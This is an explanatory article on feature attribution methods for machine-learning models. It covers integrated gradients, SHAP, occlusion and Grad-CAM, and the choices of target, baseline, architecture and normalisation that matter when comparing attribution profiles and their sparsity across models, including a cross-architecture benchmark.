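# Comparing feature attributions across models, and what their sparsity shows

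## What a feature-attribution profile is

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its share of responsibility for that output. The parts may be pixels or larger regions in an image classifier, words or tokens (the word fragments that the model reads) in a language model, or the columns of a loan application in a credit model. Feature attribution is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who looks for the spurious feature behind a wrong prediction. Lenders in the United States also have a legal motive, since they must tell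 a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, and one bank has proposed a procedure that picks those reasons by their attribution scores.

A *feature* is any unit of input that receives a score. The *target* is the output quantity being explained, such as the probability that a classifier gives to a class, or the logit, the raw value from which it computes that probability. An *attribution method*, as defined in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is a function that takes a model and an input with d features and returns a list of d scores, one per feature. That list is the input's *attribution profile*. The term also refers to the scores collected over a fixed set of inputs.

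The choice of target can change the scores a good deal. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a unit that adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a curve that flattens out at 1. With one input at 100 and the other at 0, the first accounts for the output's whole rise from 0.5 to 1, so it scores 0.5. With both at 100, the output still rises only to 1, so each input scores 0.25. If the target is the sum before the sigmoid, the first input scores 100 in both cases.

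Every score also needs a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. The *baseline* is the reference input that represents this absence, such as a black image or a vector of zeros in place of the numbers a language model uses to represent a word. Fixing the target and baseline does not determine the scores. As Wang and colleagues point out, d unknown scores and a single output form an underdetermined system with infinitely many solutions, so each method has to add its own assumptions about what importance is.

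### Two models with known profiles

Two small models, f1 and f2, avoid this difficulty. Each reads four binary features and outputs a weighted sum of them:

f1 = 0.2x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.1x3 + 0.4x4

f2 = 0.0x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.7x3 + 0.2x4

Take the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with every feature present, and the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0), with every feature absent. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Their profiles are simply their coefficients:

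| Model | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| f2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

These profiles are exact in that switching off any subset of features lowers the model's output by the sum of their scores. This holds because no feature in a linear model alters the effect of another. Switching off x3 lowers f2 by 0.7 whatever the values of the other three features, and switching off x3 and x4 together lowers it by 0.9. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call this property Sensitivity-n, where n is the number of features removed. They prove that five common methods have it for every n only when the model behaves linearly, and that in this case all five return the same scores. The methods give different scores when the model is nonlinear.

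### The main methods

The cheapest respectable method is *gradient times input*. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes as feature i moves slightly, and the score is

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues read the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. For x3 in f2, the gradient is 0.7 and the input is 1, so the score is 0.7. At the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the gradient for x3 is still 0.7, but the product is 0, which is correct because x3 is absent and contributes nothing to the output of 0.3. Ancona and colleagues distinguish the gradient, which describes the effect of a small change to the input, from the product, which estimates what the feature contributed.

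Gradients can understate a feature's contribution when the model's output saturates. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with input 1 and baseline 0. The output rises by 0.993 from baseline to input, and the single feature must account for the whole increase. But the curve is almost flat at the input, so gradient times input is only 0.034.

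*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated example, the average includes the steep early part of the curve, so it equals the full 0.993. In f1 and f2, the gradient is constant along the line, so the average is again the coefficient. For a deep network, the integral is approximated by a sum, typically over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

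*Occlusion* needs no gradient at all. It sets one feature to its baseline value, runs the model once more and records the drop:

f(x) − f(x with feature i at baseline)

For images, the usual version of occlusion, which Ancona and colleagues trace to Zeiler and Fergus, slides a grey patch across the picture. The scores depend on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, they concentrate on the main subject of the photograph only when the patch is large. Occlusion can also miss redundant features. If either of two features is enough for the model's answer, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

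*Shapley-based scores* deal with redundancy and interaction by brute force. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Features join the input one at a time, each earns the change in output at the moment it joins, and the score is its average earning over all possible orders. In symbols,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

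where S runs over the sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output with only the features in S present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this formula, and showed that no other additive scoring rule meets three conditions they consider desirable. The price is computation. Four features give 16 subsets, and each further feature doubles the number, so in practice most programs sample.

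SHAP handles an absent feature by averaging over background data instead of inserting one fixed baseline. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the score wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. These scores equal the coefficients of f1 and f2 only if the background is all zeros. If x3 were present in nine background rows out of ten, its score in f2 would fall from 0.7 to 0.07, even though the model is unchanged.

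*Relevance propagation* works backwards through the layers of a network. It starts with the output value and hands it down, each unit dividing what it has received among the units that feed it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight into unit j. In f2, which has a single layer, x3 supplies 0.7 of the total, so it receives an attribution of 0.7. The version of DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) propagates differences from a reference activation, which gives it an explicit baseline. This family is closely related to the gradient methods. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic propagation rule reduces to gradient times input in networks of piecewise linear units, if the calculation includes the bias terms.

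Some attribution rules, such as relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues show that these two methods can give different profiles to two networks that produce the same output for every input. A method that always gives such networks the same profile has a property they call *implementation invariance*. Without it, a difference between two models' profiles doesn't necessarily mean that the models compute different functions, which makes comparing them harder.

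*Class activation maps* apply to convolutional networks, image models whose layers scan a picture for local patterns. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. The map is a weighted sum of these grids Aₖ with negative values set to zero, ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ). In Grad-CAM, a common variant, the weight wₖ is the gradient of the class score averaged over grid k. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. As Sarpong and Commey note, the scores do not divide the output among the pixels, and the method does not apply to models like f1 and f2, which have no convolutional layer.

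### Completeness

A method has *completeness* if its scores add up to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline:

Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

For f1 the check is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1 − 0, and for f2 it is 0.0 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1 − 0. Names for essentially the same condition include conservation, summation-to-delta, efficiency and local accuracy. The condition is appealing because it makes the scores shares of a definite total.

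Integrated gradients and Shapley scores satisfy completeness on any model that meets mild technical conditions, but gradient times input and occlusion can violate it. Two functions whose inputs interact show the difference. Sarpong and Commey use the product x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), and Sundararajan and colleagues use the smaller of x1 and x2 at the input (1, 3). With a zero baseline, both outputs rise from 0 to 1.

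| Method | Scores for x1·x2 | Sum | Scores for min(x1, x2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Occlusion counts the joint effect twice, because removing either feature destroys all of it. The two complete methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, disagree about the minimum. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x1 is always the smaller, so the gradient for x2 is zero and integrated gradients assigns everything to x1. In the Shapley calculation, the feature added second gets credit for the whole rise, and each feature is added second half the time, so the two share the credit equally. The first profile is therefore concentrated and the second even, for the same function at the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues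 concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

A profile can be complete and still wrong, because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, not how that sum is divided among the features. Scores of 0.25 for each feature are complete for both f1 and f2 but wrong for both. For example, removing x3 lowers f2 by 0.7. On large non-linear models, different methods divide the total very differently. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

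### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a profile reflects what the model's output depends on. *Plausibility* is how convincing the profile looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Its example is a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

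*Accuracy*, whether the model's answer is correct, is a separate property. Suppose that the four features describe chest scans, that x1 records a shadow on the lung, and that x3 records a mark that one hospital prints on its images. That hospital treats the sicker patients, so the mark predicts disease in the test data even though it is unrelated to the lungs. Such a feature is a *shortcut*. The profile of f2, with 0.7 on the mark, is perfectly faithful and the diagnosis may well be correct, but a radiologist would find the profile absurd. If we swap the scores for x1 and x3 to get (0.7, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2), the diagnosis is as correct as before and the radiologist is satisfied, but the profile is now false because f2 ignores the shadow.

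Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The system would help people make better decisions, since sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but the highlights reflect nothing about how the model reached those answers. Human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness. Agreement with the correct answer cannot test it either, because an explanation of a wrong prediction has to be as faithful as any other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

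Experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) support treating a model's robustness and the plausibility of its explanations as separate properties. The paper examines explanation-guided learning, which uses a model's explanations as part of its training signal, in a controlled setting with a shortcut. Models selected for robustness did not necessarily give more plausible explanations, and more plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut.

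Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's true reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues define it in terms of the model's behaviour for a particular input. The second definition is more modest and better matches what most of these methods can detect. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley scores depend only on the function a network computes, so they give identical profiles to two networks that compute the same function through different internal steps. Even a perfectly faithful profile of this kind is therefore evidence about which inputs mattered, and at best indirect evidence about the model's reasoning.

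The faithfulness of a profile is also hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. But Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. We can read the right profiles for f1 and f2 off their formulas, but we can't do this for a trained network.

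The profile of f2 is more concentrated than that of f1. In f2, x3 alone holds 70 per cent of the total, whereas the largest score in f1, for x4, is 40 per cent. The input, target and baseline are the same for these two models, and the methods that apply agree. With real models, any of these may change from one profile to the next. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement between two methods about a prediction is informative about the model only so far as the methods share such choices. The same caution applies when one method is used on two models. A difference between two profiles may therefore not reflect a difference between the models. Even if it does, the more concentrated profile may not show better reasoning.

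## What must be held fixed before two models' profiles are compared

Two trained networks are rarely as well matched as f1 and f2. One may make far more confident predictions than the other, a blank input may resemble the training data of only one of them, and their layers may not correspond.

### The target

Suppose that two binary classifiers each compute a logit z and turn it into a probability p with a sigmoid. By the chain rule,

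∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

Suppose two models have equal logit gradients, but the first gives its answer a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.999. The probability gradient is the logit gradient times p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.001 for the second, so the second model's probability gradients are about 210 times smaller. The second model therefore hardly seems to respond to its input when judged by raw scores. Switching to the log-probability does not help, because its factor is 1 − p, which is 300 times smaller for the second model.

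Within one gradient-times-input profile, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so each feature keeps its share of the total. But the factor varies between inputs and is largest at p = 0.5. When profiles are averaged over many inputs, those with p near 0.5 therefore dominate, and they may be different inputs for each model. Integrated gradients has a similar problem within a single input, because p changes along the path. The part of the path where p is near 0.5 counts most, and that part may lie in a different place for each model.

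Logits avoid the factor, but they can differ between models that make identical predictions. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same quantity to all of them changes no prediction. Suppose one model's logits are 2x1 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy", and a second model's are 2x1 + 5x2 and 5x2. The two models give identical probabilities for every input. But at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the profile of the "disease" logit is (2, 0) in the first model and (2, 5) in the second. The difference between the "disease" and "healthy" logits has the profile (2, 0) in both models. This difference is usually the safer target for comparing classifiers.

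The two models' profiles must also explain the same answer. Many studies explain whichever class the model predicts, so if one network calls a picture a wolf and the other a husky, their profiles explain different predictions. The problem is worse for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers three targets for explaining the next token: the logit of one chosen token, the direction in which the whole predicted distribution is most sensitive, and the model's confidence, measured by the length of its final internal vector. In the paper's example, a language model translating Dante strongly favours "world" for the Italian "mondo", so a single logit is a sensible target. For a phrase with no word-by-word equivalent, the model spreads its probability over several tokens that would each begin a different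 translation, so the logit of any one of them explains a rather arbitrary choice. Two models could easily rank different tokens first there even if they interpret the Italian in the same way.

The mismatch can be obvious with longer answers. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score each prompt token by its effect on the probability of the model's own response. When they asked several small models what year Albert Einstein visited Mars, gpt-neo returned a run of blank spaces. Its profile describes how the prompt affected those blanks, so there is little point in comparing it with the profile of a sentence. Their method computes the probability of a given response by forcing it through the model, so an experimenter could force the same response through both models. That fixes the target, though the response may be one that neither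 model would have written.

### The baseline

A complete method's scores sum to f(x) − f(b), so they depend on a model's output at the baseline as much as on its output at the input. If two classifiers both give a scan a probability of 0.9, but give a blank image 0.1 and 0.6, their scores sum to 0.8 and 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is near zero. They add that this isn't enough, because an adversarial image, one with tiny and carefully designed changes, can produce an output near zero for a class and still be full of content. With such an image as the baseline, the scores would partly reflect the baseline's content.

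The baseline also determines which features can receive a nonzero score. In the chest scan example, x3 is a hospital's printed mark. If the experimenter's "blank" is an empty exposure from that hospital, with the mark on it, the baseline becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). The profile of f2 then changes from (0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) to (0.0, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2), and no longer shows the shortcut on which the model mostly relies. The profile of f1 loses only 0.1. Using the same baseline for both models was therefore not enough to make the comparison informative.

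Shapley methods raise a similar issue because they need a rule for the output when some features are unknown. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an interventional rule, which fills in the unknown features from reference data regardless of the known ones, from a conditional rule, which fills them in with values that the known features make likely. The two rules agree only when the features are independent. Suppose that the shadow x1 and the mark x3 always occur together, that the other two features are independent, and that each feature is present in half the scans. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the interventional scores for f2 are (0, 0.05, 0.35, 0.1). The conditional scores are (0.175, 0.05, 0.175, 0.1), because knowing whether the shadow is present also reveals whether the mark is. The top feature's share falls from 70 per cent to 35, and half of the mark's credit goes to the shadow, which f2 ignores.

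Text has no obvious blank input to use as a baseline, so one popular choice is to replace a word with a special symbol called a mask token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that this substitution measures a feature's role only if the model was trained on inputs with missing tokens. Otherwise, the change in output shows how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which a varying fraction of tokens has been masked, so for that model a mask does represent missing information. An ordinary language model that predicts the next word isn't trained this way. If both models receive masked prompts, part of the difference between their profiles may come from this difference in training. Madsen and colleagues work for the company that built Steerling-8B, and their general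 argument doesn't establish how large the effect is, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be zero.

Integrated gradients has this difficulty along its whole path. A language model receives words as vectors from a fixed table. The straight line from the all-zero vector to a word's vector runs through points that are almost never in the table, except at the word itself, so the method averages gradients at inputs the model never saw. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the all-zero vector is not a valid text input, but they defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. This tendency may be stronger in one model than in another. Liu and colleagues mention a later variant, by Sanyal and Ren, that adapts the path to the table's discrete set of vectors.

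The harm the path does seems to depend on the model. Liu and colleagues deleted the 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens that each method scored highest, then measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. A larger fall counts in the method's favour. They used LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and a set of German–English translations.

| Model and data | Random deletion | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
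|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

Integrated gradients does much worse than the method that needs less compute on two of these models, about as well on a third, and better on Gemma-3 4B, where it beat every other method Liu and colleagues tried. They suggest that Gemma-3's mixture of layers, some attending to nearby text and some to all of it, may favour one kind of method over another. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 gives the opposite result on the same translation data.

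Their calculation used 20 points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so non-linear. The same number of points may therefore be accurate for one model and crude for another. The error should be equal across models, and an experimenter can check it by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(b).

### Two networks, one function

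Even with the target and baseline settled, some methods respond to how a network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure of implementation invariance with two small networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

The formulas' inner values differ only when x1 is below 1, where both outputs are 0, so the two networks compute the same function. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

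Integrated gradients depends only on the function, so it gives the same scores for two networks that compute the same function. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output stays at 0 for the first half and then rises, with a gradient of 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. The scores are therefore 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2.

DeepLIFT works backwards unit by unit, multiplying the ratios of each unit's change in output to its change in input. In f, the last unit's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, a ratio of one half, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1 that reach it. In g, the subtraction of 1 happens a layer earlier, so the first unit turns a change of 3 into a change of 2, and the last unit has a ratio of one, which leaves the contributions reaching it unchanged.

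| Method | Scores on f | Scores on g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Both DeepLIFT profiles are complete, but x1 receives 75 per cent of the absolute attribution in f and 67 per cent in g, even though the two models behave identically. The concentrations differ because the chain rule, which holds for true gradients whatever intermediate steps the network takes, does not generally hold for DeepLIFT's ratios of finite changes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can produce either of two such sets of weights for accidental reasons, such as the starting values.

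Relevance propagation also violates implementation invariance. Gradient times input satisfies it, and so does LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Methods that use an internal layer, such as Grad-CAM, are not guaranteed to satisfy it in general. Implementation invariance is a minimum requirement for comparing models, and a fairly weak one. It applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function, which two separately trained models almost never do, and it doesn't show whether a method works equally well on both.

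### Why a method can fit one architecture and not another

How well Grad-CAM suits a model can depend on the model's design. Its weights, which are averaged gradients, suit a convolutional network that computes its class score by averaging each grid over the whole image and adding up the results. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and relates them by *attention*, in which each patch takes in a weighted mixture of information from the others. The original vision transformer computes the class score from an extra "class token" that collects information from the patches, so the score is not a simple sum over places in the image.

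The experimenter must also choose a layer, and the last layer is not equivalent across architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to the final feature map of most of its networks. This would have produced nothing for the standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, because only the class token feeds the output and the final patches receive no gradient, so the paper used the input of the last block instead. Such details affected the results. A measure of how much the map changes under small disturbances of the image was about seven times higher for ViT-B/16 in one implementation (1.94) than in another (0.27) that used different software and a different layer.

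Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's simple average with a ratio of higher derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues argue that when every patch attends to every other, terms in the denominator can cancel and leave it close to zero, which makes the weights very large. Grad-CAM++ had an instability of 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. In a rerun on 100 images, its instability on ViT-B/16 had a median of about 2, a mean of 18 and a maximum of 523, so a few images account for most of the mean. On another transformer, MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were almost equally stable on Swin-B, where patches attend only within local windows.

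### The benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks

These cases come from a benchmark that tests whether an attribution method that works on one architecture also works on others. Nishankar and colleagues explained the predictions of eight trained image networks, or backbones, on the same 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs. The backbones were the convolutional ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2-B2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that takes less compute. The target was always the class that the backbone predicted, and they applied the same min-max scaling to every map.

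Six of the 13 methods use gradients: saliency (the plain gradient), integrated gradients, gradient times input, GradientSHAP, SmoothGrad and VarGrad. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are two more methods. Attention rollout and AttnLRP trace information through attention layers and ran only on ViT-B/16. The last three are occlusion, LIME and RISE. RISE hides random parts of the image with masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output.

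The main test was the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-scored pixel falls inside a box around the object. These are the results for seven methods on five of the backbones:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
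| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The ranking of attribution methods carries over only weakly from one backbone to another. The average rank correlation between backbones was 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.48, whereas shuffled rankings would give about zero. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 the correlation was 0.17.

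The boxes are large and central, so a random pixel lands inside one about 61 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is below chance, and its perfect scores elsewhere are less impressive than they look. Nishankar and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on six of the gradient and CAM methods, measuring the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18 on this test. Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any backbone.

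The likeliest explanation for EfficientViT-B2's low pointing score is that Grad-CAM fails on this design. The score would also be low if the model depended on the background, since a faithful map would then point there, but the other methods make this unlikely. On the same backbone, SmoothGrad finds the object 92 per cent of the time and LIME 90 per cent, and VarGrad places 0.57 of its attribution inside the outline, almost the same as its 0.58 on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which is that linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every location. Over 20 images, EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much from place to place as Swin's did. Someone who used only Grad-CAM would have concluded that the network relies on the background.

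The same failure affects how concentrated the attributions appear. The benchmark's sparseness measure rises as fewer pixels hold the attribution. From ResNet-50 to EfficientViT-B2, sparseness rises from 0.60 to 0.75 with Grad-CAM and from 0.47 to 0.79 with Grad-CAM++, but falls slightly with saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion. So whether EfficientViT-B2 has the sparser profile depends on the method. Only Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ make it look much sparser, and they are the two methods that no longer locate the object.

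LIME had the highest sparseness, from 0.76 to 0.90 across the backbones, while RISE stayed below 0.04. Part of this gap comes from resolution. LIME scores whole regions of the image, and Grad-CAM often computes a 7 × 7 grid that software enlarges to 224 × 224 pixels, whereas the gradient methods score every pixel separately. A coarse map can look selective because its regions are large. For this reason, Nishankar and colleagues do not treat sparseness as a measure of quality.

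The faithfulness tests did not establish which method to trust on each backbone. Faithfulness correlation, a common test, alters random sets of pixels and checks whether the attribution scores match the changes in output. Its averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single images varied by more than 0.2 around them. A statistical test could not distinguish the 11 methods that ran on every backbone (p = 0.57). This result may reflect the settings more than the methods, because each trial altered only 224 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, and each image had 20 trials rather than the software's default of 100. A second measure, faithfulness estimate, changed sign between backbones, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. Its result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

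The benchmark is a preprint, and its main results come from a single random seed. The backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences between architectures are mixed up with differences in size. Grad-CAM scored 0.70 on the smaller EfficientViT and 0.55 on the larger, which may be partly due to capacity. All the networks were public checkpoints, and their training may also have differed. Eight networks are enough to detect large gaps between methods but not small ones. Nishankar and colleagues claim only the direction of the failures, which seems well supported because Grad-CAM fails at both sizes of EfficientViT and on both pointing tests.

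### Methods that use only inputs and outputs

A natural alternative is to use methods that don't depend on a model's internals. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley sampling only require changing the input and reading the output, so they involve no choice of layer, make no assumptions about attention, and work on models whose weights are secret.

The benchmark partly supports this reply. Across the eight backbones, the pointing score varies by 0.45 for Grad-CAM and 0.56 for Grad-CAM++, but by only 0.14 for LIME, the smallest spread of any method that ran on all eight. However, it varies by 0.30 for occlusion and 0.24 for RISE, similar to the 0.27 for SmoothGrad, which needs gradients. LIME does not depend on a particular layer, but neither do gradient methods that work on the input. The black-box methods were also slow, with occlusion taking 11 seconds per image and LIME 1.5 seconds, compared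 with about 0.02 seconds for SmoothGrad.

The main weakness of the reply is that a model's internal structure still affects how it responds to unusual inputs, and these methods rely largely on such inputs. A grey patch or a mask token may have little effect on one network and disrupt another. Occlusion measures both reactions accurately, since they are part of the function each model computes, but the difference between them may not reflect how the models treat ordinary images or sentences.

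Shilpika and colleagues try to escape this by using no baseline at all. Their score for the prompt token at position μ is

A_μ = log [ Pr(response | prompt) / Pr(response | prompt with token μ unknown) ]

The denominator is the average probability of the response when each token in the vocabulary is placed in turn at position μ, weighted by how well that token fits the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule gives these weights from the model's own next-token probabilities. Implausible replacements get little weight, so the average mostly reflects text that could have appeared in the model's training data.

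This removes the artificial blank, but the reference now depends on the model. In a prompt about a police officer, Llama-3.2-1B ranked "customs" and "security" above "police" as the second word. Another model would rank the words differently, and so have a different denominator, even if both models used the word "police" in the same way to produce the response. The method also needs the log-probabilities of all tokens, which are easy to obtain from a model run locally but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. The evidence so far covers only seven prompts and eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

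Two language models can also have different input features even when the comparison ignores their internals, because they can split the same text into different tokens. Shilpika and colleagues used a prompt that began with the label "Sentence:". The label was a single token with a high score in every model they plotted except gpt-neo, where the word was split into two tokens and scored lower.

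## Putting scores on one scale and one set of features

The scale of attribution scores depends on both the method and the model. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) gives an example from image models. RISE scores are differences in probability between 0 and 1, PolyCAM scores are products of internal activations and can be any positive number, and SmoothGrad scores are mostly small values around zero. Scores from a single method can also differ in scale between models. For example, the probability gradients of an uncertain classifier can be hundreds of times larger than those of a confident one. Researchers therefore *normalise* profiles, or rescale them, before comparing them. Comparing language models with different tokenizers also requires matching their tokens to the same words.

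### Rescaling the scores

Consider a third linear model, f3 = 3x1 − 2x2 + x3 + 0x4. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with an all-zero baseline, its profile is (3, −2, 1, 0) and its output rises by 2. The feature x2 counts against the output and x4 has no effect. Seven common rules give seven different results:

| Rule | Formula | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute scores | aᵢ / Σⱼ abs(aⱼ) | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
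| Output change | aᵢ / (f(x) − f(b)) | 1.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Min-max | (aᵢ − min a) / (max a − min a) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Min-max of absolute scores | the same, with abs(a) for a | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Z-score | (aᵢ − mean a) / (standard deviation of a) | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Softmax | exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Rank | position from highest to lowest | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

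Dividing by the sum of absolute scores keeps the signs, the zeros and the ratios between scores, but discards their overall size. A model with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 gets the same normalized scores as one with 0.0007 and 0.0001, although the second hardly responds to either feature. A fair comparison should therefore report the output change alongside the normalized scores.

Dividing by the output change also keeps zeros and ratios, and it keeps signs when the change is positive. With a complete method the results sum to 1, so each is a share of the change. These shares can become very large when features oppose each other. Scores of 0.50 and −0.49 give an output change of 0.01, so the shares are 50 and −49. If the scores are 0.49 and −0.50, the change is −0.01, and the feature that raised the output gets a share of −49. But dividing by the output change can show that a method is incomplete.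 For gradient times input on the saturated one-feature model, it gives the feature 0.034/0.993, or 3 per cent, which shows that the scores leave out most of the change. Dividing by the sum of absolute scores instead gives the feature 100 per cent.

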